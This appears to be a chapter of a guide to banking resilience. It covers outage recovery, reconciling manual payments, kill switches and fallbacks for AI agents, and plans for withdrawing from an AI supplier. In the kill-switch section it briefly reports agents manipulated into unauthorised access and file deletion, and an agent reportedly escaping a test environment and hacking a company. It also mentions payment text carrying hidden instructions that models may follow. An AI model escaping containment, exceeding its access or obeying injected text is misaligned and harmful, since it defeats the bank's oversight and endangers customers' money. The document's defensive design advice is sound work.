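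Engineers upgraded the scheduler on Sunday 17 June. On Monday night it ran slowly and several batches failed, but staff re-ran them by hand and finished the night's work. On Tuesday they removed the upgrade. They had tested removing the original upgrade, but the one they installed included an extra patch that made it incompatible with the old version. Jobs vanished from the queues, and staff began reloading them manually.

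By Wednesday morning NatWest's Tuesday batch was nearly finished, but Ulster Bank's was not. By Thursday Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, so each new day's processing started before the previous day's had finished. Files from several days interfered with each other in the system, which added to the backlog. NatWest's processing was stable by the start of 25 June, but Ulster Bank's didn't fully recover until 10 July. A system for international trade and bonds took until 18 July to clear its delays.

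The failure affected at least 6.5 million customers in the UK. Cash machines showed old balances, some transactions were missing and others duplicated, and people whose wages hadn't arrived in their accounts risked going overdrawn. The banks partly made up for this by letting customers spend up to £200 on debit cards under a stand-in limit. They paid about £70 million in redress to UK customers, and the FCA fined them £42 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined them another £14 million, according to the Bank of England's *PRA fines Royal Bank of Scotland, Natwest Bank and Ulster Bank* (2014).

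The regulator criticised the group's testing but found its handling of the incident satisfactory. It had brought in extra staff and found new ways to speed up the batches. Simple arithmetic helps to explain why a competent response can still take weeks:

days to clear the backlog = days of work waiting ÷ (days of work the system can do in a day − 1)

New work keeps arriving while a bank clears a backlog, so only the capacity beyond each day's work reduces it. If a system can do 1.2 days of work in a day, a two-day backlog takes ten days to clear. At twice that speed, it takes about a day and a half. RBS later gave its banks four separate schedulers and said that processing then ran twice as fast (RBS, 2014). Spare capacity largely determines how long a bank takes to recover, even though it looks wasteful on an ordinary night.

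### Switching back to the main system

A bank returning from manual operation first needs a cut-off. The duty manager might announce that the manual desk will stop at 18:00 and that M-500 is the last form. Payments up to M-500 stay in the manual record, and later ones go through the main system. If a form is unfinished at 18:00, the desk either completes it or marks it void. If the form is voided, the customer's instruction goes into the main system. Nobody should leave a form half-done, because two people might each finish it.

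The moment of the failure is a harder boundary to pin down. A customer whose transfer froze at 09:58 may have asked the manual desk at 10:30 to send it again. If the main system had sent the money before it stopped, or sends it after restarting, the payee gets it twice. The two payments have different references, so a search for repeated references won't find them. Staff have to look for payments with the same customer, payee and amount, then ask the customer about each match, since both payments may be intended, such as two months' rent to a landlord.

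Staff must then load the manual payments into the ledger as records of money that has already moved, because a clerk who types them into the ordinary payment screen will pay everyone again. The bank needs a "record only" entry type for this, and should build it well before any outage. Staff can first load ten payments with the outside connections closed and confirm that the software doesn't try to send anything. The software should reject any entry whose form number is already in the ledger and show it to a person.

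The Irish hospitals reconnected in three stages. They restored internal systems without internet access, then allowed some internet use, and finally returned to normal. A bank could similarly load and reconcile its manual payments first, then reconnect to the central bank, and let customers back in last.

The bank next processes the ordinary payments that piled up during the outage. RBS's experience suggests finishing one business day before starting the next. Within each day, the bank should post money coming in before money going out, so that a customer doesn't go overdrawn because the software processed her rent before her wages. The bank should hold off on interest and overdraft fees until the balances are right, so that it can calculate them as if every payment had gone through on its proper date.

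### Reconciling 500 payments

Suppose the desk made 500 payments worth €6,000,000. While loading them, tired clerks entered three forms twice (€4,200, €900 and €15,000) and missed one for €7,350. For simplicity, no forms were void. The bank has three records to compare:

| Record | Entries | Different form numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper forms | 500 | 500 | €6,000,000 |
| Ledger after loading | 502 | 499 | €6,012,750 |
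| Central bank's statement | 500 | 500 | €6,000,000 |

The ledger has two entries too many, which could mean two duplicates, or three duplicates and one missing payment, or something worse. Counting the different form numbers settles it:

duplicates = 502 entries − 499 different numbers = 3

missing payments = 500 forms − 499 different numbers = 1

Sorting the ledger by form number puts the duplicates next to each other and leaves a gap where the payment is missing. A spreadsheet does this in seconds, and two people with the paper forms and a printout could do it in about an hour.

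The amounts then have to account for the whole difference. The duplicates add €20,100 and the missing payment takes away €7,350, which leaves €12,750, exactly the ledger's excess. If €270 were still unexplained, a clerk might have swapped two digits, for example by typing €630 as €360. Swapping two neighbouring digits always produces a difference divisible by nine, which bookkeepers have long used as a clue.

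In this example, the central bank's statement matches the forms, so the money moved correctly and only the ledger is wrong. The clerks reverse the three duplicates and add the missing entry. If the central bank's total were €6,020,100 instead, the desk would have actually paid three people twice, and someone would have to call them and ask for the money back. A total of €5,992,650 would mean the €7,350 never left the bank and the payee is still waiting for it.

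## Building and using a kill switch

A computer that crashes stops by itself and the manual desk can take over, but an AI system that makes mistakes without crashing keeps running until somebody stops it. A bank therefore needs a kill switch, a control that lets an authorised person immediately halt or restrict an AI system or other automated process. Building the switch is fairly easy. It's harder to decide beforehand who may use it, when, and what happens to the payments afterwards. The best-documented failure to decide these things in advance happened at an American stockbroker and involved ordinary software, not AI.

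### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, set out what happened that morning in an order issued in October 2013.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm had just added code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started that day. The new code reused a flag, an on-off setting attached to an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the software. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and nobody checked the work.

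When the market opened, flagged orders reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the counter that tracked this to another part of the code in 2005 and never retested Power Peg afterward. The server therefore kept sending orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

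Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but nobody treated them as alerts. Knight had no procedure for an incident like this, so its engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too.

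The loss averaged about $10 million a minute while the software ran. Staff could have stopped it by disconnecting the router from the exchanges, without first diagnosing the fault. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block an order.

In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US deposit insurer, cites Knight as a warning about AI agents. He says an agent that takes one bad action may take a thousand more within 20 seconds. The article gives Knight's loss as $440 million, the firm's own early estimate.

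### Stop controls in trading

The SEC fined Knight $12 million under Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like mistakes. These controls act before an order reaches the exchange, so they don't depend on anybody noticing a problem.

EU Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. At all times, its compliance staff must have access to the kill functionality or be able to contact someone who does. The firm must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat. When a strategy reaches the limit, the system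 switches off automatically until a designated employee turns it back on.

A bank could apply that last rule almost unchanged to an AI agent that handles payments. But cancelling everything is more serious for a bank than for a trading firm, because a cancelled payment may leave a family's rent unpaid, while a cancelled order to buy shares usually means a missed opportunity.

### Who can stop what

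A hypothetical bank has a fraud model that scores payments and a repair agent that corrects the account numbers on stuck payments and resends them automatically. The bank has to make five decisions about each system.

| Decision | Fraud model | Repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the switch stops | The model's scores reaching the payment software | The agent's access to payments |
| Who may use it | The duty manager or a senior fraud analyst | The duty manager or any repair clerk |
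| What triggers it | A set share of missed fraud | Wrong corrections in an hourly sample |
| What state it leaves | Fixed rules decide | Clerks make the corrections |
| Payments in progress | Those with a score continue, and the rest go to the rules | Clerks find out which ones have left before sending any again |

Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that the authority to shut off the AI has to belong to a named person, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters most. Instant payments run day and night, so someone needs that authority at all hours. Keeping one person at a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people working 35 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Having people on call is cheaper, but they need time to wake up and log in. An automatic limit on the agent's payments can contain the damage in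 the meantime.

Stopping the agent should take one person, but restarting it should take two. An unnecessary stop creates a few hours of extra work, while a hasty restart could repeat the fault. The bank should also promise in writing not to discipline anyone who uses the switch in good faith, since a clerk who fears blame will wait until the fault is obvious. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker that the plan should name who informs the regulator and the customers. Otherwise the person who stopped the agent may spend the next hour making those calls.

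### Slow, restrict, require approval, stop

Meghji recommends slowing the AI down, then limiting what it may do, then having a person approve its actions before stopping it, instead of relying on a single stop button. The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft likewise uses "kill switch" for anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the AI to people.

The steps differ in how many staff they need. Say the repair agent makes 50 corrections an hour, of which 30 are on payments under €100. A clerk needs ten minutes to make a correction from scratch and three minutes to check one that the agent proposes.

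| Step | What the agent still does | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 corrections an hour | 7 |
| Restrict | Payments under €100 only | 4 |
| Require approval | Proposes every correction, and a clerk approves it | 3 |
| Stop | Nothing | 9 |

Approval needs the fewest clerks here and is safer than slowing or restricting the agent, so this bank might go straight to it. But clerks may start approving everything. The board's draft advises firms to investigate when people consistently accept an agent's recommendations unchanged. A bank could add a few deliberately wrong corrections to the queue and see whether the clerks catch them, provided the software can't send those payments.

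When the agent is fully stopped, the bank needs nine clerks to keep up with corrections. Eight clerks can make 48 an hour, so the queue grows by two an hour, which is manageable for a day. If someone may have hijacked the agent, the duty manager should skip the earlier steps and stop it completely.

Nobody can approve an instant payment within ten seconds, so a fraud model needs different intermediate steps. For example, the bank could leave the model running but refuse large payments to new payees.

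### Cutting the AI off from outside

Typing "stop" into a chat window is a poor kill switch because it works only if the agent obeys. A case study in the Financial Stability Board's final report shows the risk. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* mentions a more serious incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

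The switch should therefore work through ordinary software that the agent can't reach. For the repair agent, it could do the following:

1. The payment software refuses anything from the agent's login.
2. The access system cancels the agent's passwords and keys, and those of any helper agents.
3. The network blocks the connection to the model's supplier.
4. The payment software sends newly stuck payments to the clerks.

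A kill switch works poorly if the agent shares a login with the clerks, because cancelling the login would lock out the people who have to take over. The board's draft recommends giving each agent its own identifier. It also suggests keeping agents out of payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment, and requiring human approval or two authorisations above a set value. Limiting an agent's access reduces the damage it can do before someone uses the switch.

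The list of connections also needs regular updating. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the board's final report as warning that agents' capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. If engineers give the repair agent access to email in March and nobody adds that connection to the switch, the agent could still write to customers in June after the bank thinks it has stopped the agent. Knight made a similar mistake when it overlooked its eighth server.

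Banks buy much of their AI, and Duffus and May point out that the vendor often holds the authority to take it offline. They want contracts to give the bank that authority and to require prompt notice of incidents and model changes. A bank that controls the connection between its payment software and an outside model can cut it without anyone's permission. But if the model sits inside a larger product, cutting the connection may stop the whole product, so the bank should ask the vendor for a setting that turns off only the AI.

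AI tools that only staff use also need a kill switch. If attackers steal an engineer's password and take over an AI assistant that the bank built for its staff, they get whatever access the bank gave the assistant, and their activity may look like normal work. Cancelling the assistant's keys removes that access but not any other access the attackers have gained.

An attacker might also want to press the switch, since turning off the fraud model would make theft easier. Each use should immediately alert a second manager by phone.

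### Payments caught halfway

When a kill switch stops the agent, the difficult payments are those the agent has sent but whose result nobody knows. Payments that haven't left the bank or have already arrived are easy to deal with.

Suppose a €640 payment, number R-7714, is stuck. The agent corrects the account number and sends the payment at 14:02:10. A clerk presses the switch one second later, before the confirmation arrives. The payment now appears on the clerks' list as "sent, not confirmed". If a clerk enters it again as a new payment and the first one went through, the payee gets €1,280.

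A unique reference prevents this. The clerk sends the payment again under the same reference, R-7714, and the payment software looks for it among the payments it has already made. If the software finds the reference, it returns the earlier confirmation and moves no money. If it doesn't, it pays the €640. The clerk doesn't have to know whether the first attempt went through. Engineers call such an operation idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once.

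The number has to come from the customer's original instruction. If an agent makes up a new number for each attempt, the software can't recognize a repeated payment. The software must also check the number and record the payment in a single step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass the check. It also has to keep old numbers for longer than any outage might last. If it deletes them after 24 hours, a clerk who clears the queue on Monday could repeat Friday's payments.

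If the clerk stopped the agent because its corrections were wrong, she will want to send R-7714 to a different account from the one the agent chose. Because the number is the same but the details differ, the software should refuse the payment and show both versions to a person. If the first payment has already gone out, the bank has to ask for the money back before deciding whether to pay again. If it hasn't, the clerk cancels it and sends the correct one.

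The same numbers help if the clerks have to move to paper. If a payment already has a number, writing it on the form makes it much easier to find payments that both the agent and the manual desk sent.

### Choosing the triggers

Knight's fault was obvious within minutes, though its cause wasn't. With silent degradation, the answers gradually get worse and there may be no obvious moment to act. Meghji thinks most institutions that use AI haven't defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so they wouldn't use the switch until the damage was done. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board prefers thresholds a firm sets before it sees the results, with separate levels for acceptable performance, further investigation and serious problems.

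Test cases with known answers are the simplest trigger. If a fraud model always gives the same score to the same payment, a single changed score is reason enough to call the supplier. If its scores normally vary, the bank has to allow for some differences.

Drift limits compare today's payments or scores with those of a normal period. A common measure is the population stability index, which divides the scores into bands and adds up, for each band:

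(share now − normal share) × ln(share now ÷ normal share)

Analysts often treat an index below 0.1 as a small change and one above 0.25 as a large one. For example, a bank might normally give 90% of payments a low score, 9% a medium score and 1% a high score, but today the shares are 80%, 17% and 3%. The index is about 0.08, which counts as small even though the share of high scores has tripled. The bank therefore needs a separate limit on that share. Drift can also be harmless, as when people pay different shops in December, so it's a better reason to investigate than to use the kill switch.

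The most direct method is to check a sample of the AI's work, but the bank still has to choose how many errors to accept. Say that clerks check 20 of the repair agent's 50 corrections each hour, after the payments have left. The agent normally gets 1% of them wrong, and a faulty update raises this to 10%. With 2,500 working hours a year, the possible triggers compare like this:

| Stop after this many errors in one sample | False alarms a year | Average time to stop a faulty agent | Payments misdirected by then |
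|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | 1.1 hours | 6 |
| 2 | 42 | 1.6 hours | 8 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 3.1 hours | 15 |

Stopping after one error would mean almost two false alarms every working day, and the clerks would soon ignore them. Waiting for three errors would sometimes cause long delays, which the average hides. About 20% of the time, the faulty agent would run for at least four hours without triggering a stop and misdirect 20 payments. With a trigger of two errors, this would happen about 2% of the time.

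Graded steps make the choice easier. After two errors, the agent needs approval for every correction, and after three it stops. If each false alarm occupies three clerks for two hours, 42 false alarms a year take about 250 staff-hours, which is a modest amount of time to spend on catching a faulty agent sooner.

### When stopping does more harm

Meghji warns that taking an AI system offline during payments or fraud screening, without a fallback, is itself an incident. This objection is partly right, as the large bank from the discussion of fraud checks shows. That bank faces €300,000 of fraud a day, and its model normally stops 80% of it. Suppose the model has deteriorated and now stops only half. The bank could leave it running, add a cap that refuses instant payments over €1,000 to new payees, or switch to its full fallback, which combines fixed rules, a value threshold, the cap and a delay.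 The costs below include the fraud that gets through and €5 for each honest payment the cap refuses, but not other false alarms.

| Arrangement | Cost on the first day | Daily cost once criminals adapt to the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Failing model alone | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Failing model with the cap | €125,000 | €175,000 |
| Full fallback without the model | €139,000 | €199,000 |
| No check | €300,000 | €300,000 or more |

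On the first day, the cheapest option is to keep the failing model and add the cap. If the repair takes weeks, the failing model alone costs least, and it would have to miss about two thirds of the fraud before the full fallback became cheaper. Turning the model off with nothing to replace it is the worst choice throughout. Duffus and May say that a kill switch without a continuity plan exists only on paper, because a manager with no replacement for the model would be right not to use the switch.

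These figures hold only if the bank knows how much fraud the model misses, which it may not know during an incident. They don't apply to a model under an attacker's control, because its past results don't predict what it will do next. They also don't apply to an agent that sends money. Even a poor fraud model stops some theft, but a faulty payment agent creates new losses and can do so very quickly, so it's better to stop the agent first and investigate afterwards.

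### What regulators ask for

The rules for AI are much looser than those for trading. In a June 2026 draft, the Reserve Bank of India asked banks for ways to override, suspend or deactivate AI models, including kill switches. It also asked for the people in charge of the models to understand them well enough to challenge their results, and for fallbacks such as manual work or a substitute model.

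Under the final guidance, issued on 3 December 2026, banks are still expected to have kill switches, but there is no uniform standard or deadline for them, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. The guidance also drops the draft's ten-year record-keeping requirement and no longer counts deterministic rule-based systems as models. The narrower definition makes it easier to keep fixed rules as a fallback, although a bank must still manage the risks of any rules that are material to its business. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that the guidance adds requirements on human oversight and output checks for AI that can use other systems and act on its own.

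The Financial Stability Board's final report of 15 October 2026 contains 12 voluntary practices. CNA reports that the board strengthened its advice on AI agents after consultation. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent needs a person's approval, and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The board also removed a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

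Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it probably won't apply to most of the AI in payments. It requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can halt them in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud, so a bank's lending model would need a stop control but its fraud model generally wouldn't. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses on that list.

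US banking regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026. Duffus and May note that the revised guidance isn't binding and leaves out generative and agentic AI, so each bank has to rely on its own controls for those systems.

Some evidence suggests that American bankers feel unready. In a survey for the first half of 2026, Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. These figures show only which area respondents thought was weakest, although American Banker's headline adds them together and says that 72% of banks "lack" the two. Some of the 34% may well have a switch that they have never tried, and some of those who chose another area may not have one.

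## Planning to withdraw from an AI system or supplier

A bank needs a disengagement plan, which sets out how to stop using an AI system or supplier, whether for a few hours or permanently, while the service continues. A kill switch takes an AI system out of service in seconds, but the arrangements behind it only have to last until somebody repairs the fault. The bank may have to stop using a system permanently if the supplier goes bankrupt, a government forbids its use, or the bank's own risk staff stop trusting it.

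A fallback that works for a day can fail over a month, because staff take breaks and holidays. The bank with the repair agent needed nine clerks to match the agent's 50 corrections an hour, assuming nobody was ever away. With a fifth of their time allowed for breaks and queries, and another fifth for absence, the bank needs about 13 clerks on its list. If it has only eight, they can correct about 31 payments an hour, and the queue grows by roughly 190 in a ten-hour day.

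### Three horizons

For the repair agent, the plan might look like this:

| | Hours | About 30 days | For good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An outage, or someone uses the kill switch | The supplier gives notice, or the agent fails a review | The supplier closes, or a government bans the model |
| Owner | Duty manager | Head of payment operations | An executive who can approve hiring |
| Substitute | Clerks, most urgent payments first | Fixed rules and clerks, or a second model the bank has already tested | Fixed rules, permanent staff and stricter checks when customers enter payments |
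| Data to recover | Payments sent but not confirmed | Past corrections, instructions to the model, test cases | A full archive that staff can read without the supplier |
| Staff to recall | Clerks on call | Former repair clerks now in other departments, and two programmers | New recruits, and people to train them |
| Contract terms to invoke | Prompt notice of incidents | Transition period, return of data | Termination, and written proof that the supplier has deleted the bank's data |

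The owner changes because a duty manager can call people in tonight but can't hire more people or move them out of another department for a month.

Waiting until the day of the withdrawal to retrieve data is risky, since a supplier that has cut the bank off may not answer requests. The bank can copy the agent's corrections to its own computers every night. If it has adapted a model on the supplier's machines, it usually can't take the model away, but it can keep the examples it used and adapt another model with them.

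### What the rules ask for

Article 28 of DORA, the EU's resilience law for financial firms, requires an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and test and review the plan. The strategy must allow for declining quality as well as failure, so it should include a decline that goes unnoticed.

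The same article lists circumstances in which the firm must be able to end the contract, such as a significant breach or evidence of weak security. Under Article 30, contracts for critical functions must also provide a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the firm moves away from it.

For AI uses that are both important and risky, the Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft recommends exit strategies that "may include" other AI suppliers or the ability to continue the service manually. As with DORA, a second AI supplier would satisfy this recommendation even if nobody could do the work by hand. The changes that CNA reports in the final text concern AI agents, not exit strategies.

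### Amsterdam Trade Bank

A transition period is worth little if the law forbids the supplier to honour it. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a small Dutch bank owned by Russia's Alfa-Bank, had this problem in 2022, although the technology it lost was not AI.

On 6 April, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the United States put Alfa-Bank and its Dutch subsidiary on its main sanctions list. Technology suppliers, reportedly including Microsoft, stopped serving the subsidiary, and other business partners withdrew too. The subsidiary could no longer operate, though it doesn't appear to have run out of money. A court in Amsterdam declared it bankrupt on 22 April. About 23,000 savers, most of them in Germany, had to turn to the Dutch deposit guarantee scheme.

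A plan for losing only AI wouldn't have saved the bank, because fixed rules are no use if they run in the cloud of a company that has to cut the bank off. Having its own servers might not have saved it either, because a bank also needs other banks willing to handle its payments. But staff could at least have seen who owed what, which is the minimum needed to close a bank in an orderly way.

### The US government and Anthropic

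The US government's break with Anthropic in 2026 is better evidence of how long it takes to remove AI, because many agencies had to remove it at the same time and had months to finish.

Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*) and gave them six months to phase it out. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed from department systems within 180 days, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

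Some agencies didn't need the six months. *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the State Department and the federal housing agency were ending all use of Anthropic's products within days. The General Services Administration, which runs central purchasing, said it would drop Anthropic from its marketplace (*Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive*, Washington Technology, 2026).

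People who used Claude directly as a tool could switch quickly. About 100 Treasury engineers moved to other companies' coding assistants, and a spokesman told FedScoop that the switch had "proceeded easily" (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). The government's personnel office stopped using Claude the same day, but it had only been testing it.

The State Department also moved fast, because it had based its internal chatbot on several models. It replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved the chatbot's knowledge cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). Employees who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the order. In payment repair, a 13-month gap would matter little if the software looks up bank codes in a current directory, but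 more if it relies on the model's training data to identify which banks have merged.

Other agencies first had to find out where they were using Claude. FedScoop checked the public AI inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in about half. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude, despite the 100 engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs had Claude inside another company's security product, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. The health department switched off staff access immediately, then told its divisions to map their dependencies and look for alternatives before changing anything else. The same order is sensible for a bank, if it has the time.

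The Defense Department missed its deadline to stop using Claude, which was part of Maven, the department's main platform for sorting intelligence, run by Palantir. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays a BBC report, says the deadline was the end of August and that analysts were still using Claude well after it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September, officials expected to move all classified work by October. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department announced it had stopped about eight months after the designation. The department hasn't explained the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude was hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven.

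Anyone who waited for the courts would have lost the whole notice period. On 27 August, six months to the day after the order, a federal judge in California overturned one of the department's two designations as "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. For now, the permanent Californian injunction and the second designation both remain in force, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Anthropic has challenged the Washington ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

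ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the Washington ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the whole government. But the ruling leaves defence contractors unsure how much they have to remove. The National Law Review raises the question of whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports a contract only indirectly, and expects some contractors to remove all Anthropic products to be safe. The court also accepted the department's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each system. A bank facing a similar order shouldn't count on an exemption for its payments.

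### Substitutes that fail together

A bank can replace a model with a second supplier's model, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) on its own computers, deterministic software, or people. Each replacement works for some causes of withdrawal but not others.

| Substitute | Supplier has an outage | Sanctions cut the bank off | Regulator bans AI for the task | Bank's own computers fail |
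|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second supplier | Works, unless both use the same cloud | Fails if the same sanctions bind both | Fails | Fails |
| Open-weight model in-house | Works | Probably works, but without support | Fails | Fails |
| Deterministic software | Works | Works if the bank runs it on its own machines | Works | Fails |
| People | Works | Works while their ordinary software does | Works | Works slowly, on paper |

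A second supplier is the easiest option to arrange and keeps quality highest, so it suits an ordinary outage or a commercial dispute. It helps least when a government causes the withdrawal. A second American supplier would not have helped Amsterdam Trade Bank, but it was enough for the US agencies because the order named only one company.

A bank can keep running an open-weight model whatever happens to its maker, and the model doesn't change unless the bank changes it. The loss in ability is now small. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December 2026. The State Department accepted a much bigger drop in ability for its chatbot, and correcting account numbers hardly needs the newest model. The bigger obstacle is getting suitable hardware and people who can run the model, which the bank can't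 do at short notice. The best open-weight model is also Chinese, so a bank that fears government bans might prefer a weaker one from elsewhere.

Two models can also fail for reasons unrelated to their suppliers. If criminals hide instructions in the text of a payment, both models may follow them. Fixed rules wouldn't, because they don't interpret text as instructions.

Rules and clerks are therefore a better base for a plan than a second model, which can be added when it's available. Clerks can also be in short supply if several fallbacks need the same people at once.

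### Thirty days to leave payment repair

Suppose the supplier ends the contract with 30 days' notice, and the bank wants to operate without a model from then on. Because the bank has eight clerks instead of 13, it needs software to do some of the work.

Many stuck payments have routine faults that a fixed rule can correct, such as a stray character or a missing bank code that the software can look up. The eight clerks can handle about 30 corrections an hour, which leaves 20 for the rules. The timetable below shows corrections an hour. The number of clerks is based, as before, on ten minutes for a correction by hand and three for checking a proposal, with the allowances for breaks and absence.

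| Days | Fixed rules | Agent, with a clerk approving | By hand | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| 8–14 | 0 (on trial) | 40 | 10 | 6 |
| 15–21 | 20 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| 22–30 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 8 |

On day 1, the head of payment operations takes charge, stops any new use of the agent and makes sure the nightly copies are complete. The agent can no longer resend payments by itself. During the first week, programmers sort last month's roughly 10,000 corrections by type of fault and write rules for the most common types. Clerks should check a sample of these corrections first, or the rules may repeat the agent's mistakes.

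In the second week, the rules run alongside the agent without changing any payments, and clerks begin making some corrections from scratch. This gives those who have only been approving proposals some practice before they need it.

The bank should decide on day 14 whether the plan is working. If the trial shows that the rules can correct only 12 payments an hour, clerks must correct the other 38, and the bank needs ten clerks to do that. It still has a week to borrow the two it lacks from another department.

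The agent stops on day 22. The bank keeps the connection for eight more days so that it can restart the agent if errors rise. On day 30, the bank cancels the agent's logins, blocks the connection and asks the supplier to confirm in writing that it has deleted the bank's data.

With no notice, the result would be much worse. The eight clerks would fall behind by 190 payments a day while the programmers wrote and tested the rules. After ten working days, about 1,900 payments would be waiting. The new rules could correct 40% of them, but the clerks would have time for only about seven extra corrections a day, so clearing the rest would take about eight months. The bank would have to return most of these payments to the customers who sent them. Writing the rules before anyone needs them takes the same work and avoids nearly all of this backlog.

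### What the model leaves behind

After an organisation withdraws an AI system, some of the system's effects can remain and keep influencing the organisation's decisions. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses the title phrase for these effects and distinguishes six kinds: damaged trust, responsibility that nobody has accepted, lost skills, contaminated data, procedures that still assume the AI is there, and unrepaired harm to particular people.

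For a payment bank, the most urgent concern may be the data the repair agent changed. Over two years the agent would have made about 250,000 corrections. If 1% of them, or 2,500, were wrong, then even if customers noticed nine in ten, 250 wrong account numbers could remain in their saved payee lists and be used for later payments. If the bank marked each number the agent changed, a simple query will find them all. Otherwise someone has to work out which numbers in those lists came from the agent.

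Procedures left in place after an AI system is removed can stop payments. For example, if a bank removes its fraud model but keeps the rule that acts on the model's score, that rule may fail closed and hold every payment, or fail open and let every payment through.

Frimpong offers a question for each kind of residue, such as whether staff could do the task competently today without the system. He also proposes a 13-step protocol that starts with a written decision to withdraw, preserves the system's outputs and logs, and then audits the data and procedures. Later steps let people challenge old decisions and make a named officer responsible for any remaining risk. The steps on preserving records and naming an officer are worth copying into any bank's disengagement plan.

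The evidence for the rest is thin. Nobody has tested the protocol. One of its two illustrative cases is a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned, and there is no public record of what happened inside the company afterwards. The other is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Harsh repayment rules and officials' decisions caused much of the harm, so the case is better evidence of how long damage lasts than of the effects that remain after a model is withdrawn.

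Frimpong acknowledges that the protocol has a weakness because it relies on organisations to write down evidence against themselves. He expects few to do so unless regulators or large customers require it and protect people who report honestly. A bank that withdraws a fraud model after wrongly blocking hundreds of customers would have the same reason to keep quiet.

### When it is too late to leave

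Some withdrawals are merely expensive, as giving up a fraud model would be. Others can't happen in the time available. A bank can withdraw without losing the service only if

time to build the substitute ≤ notice + time the service can run without one

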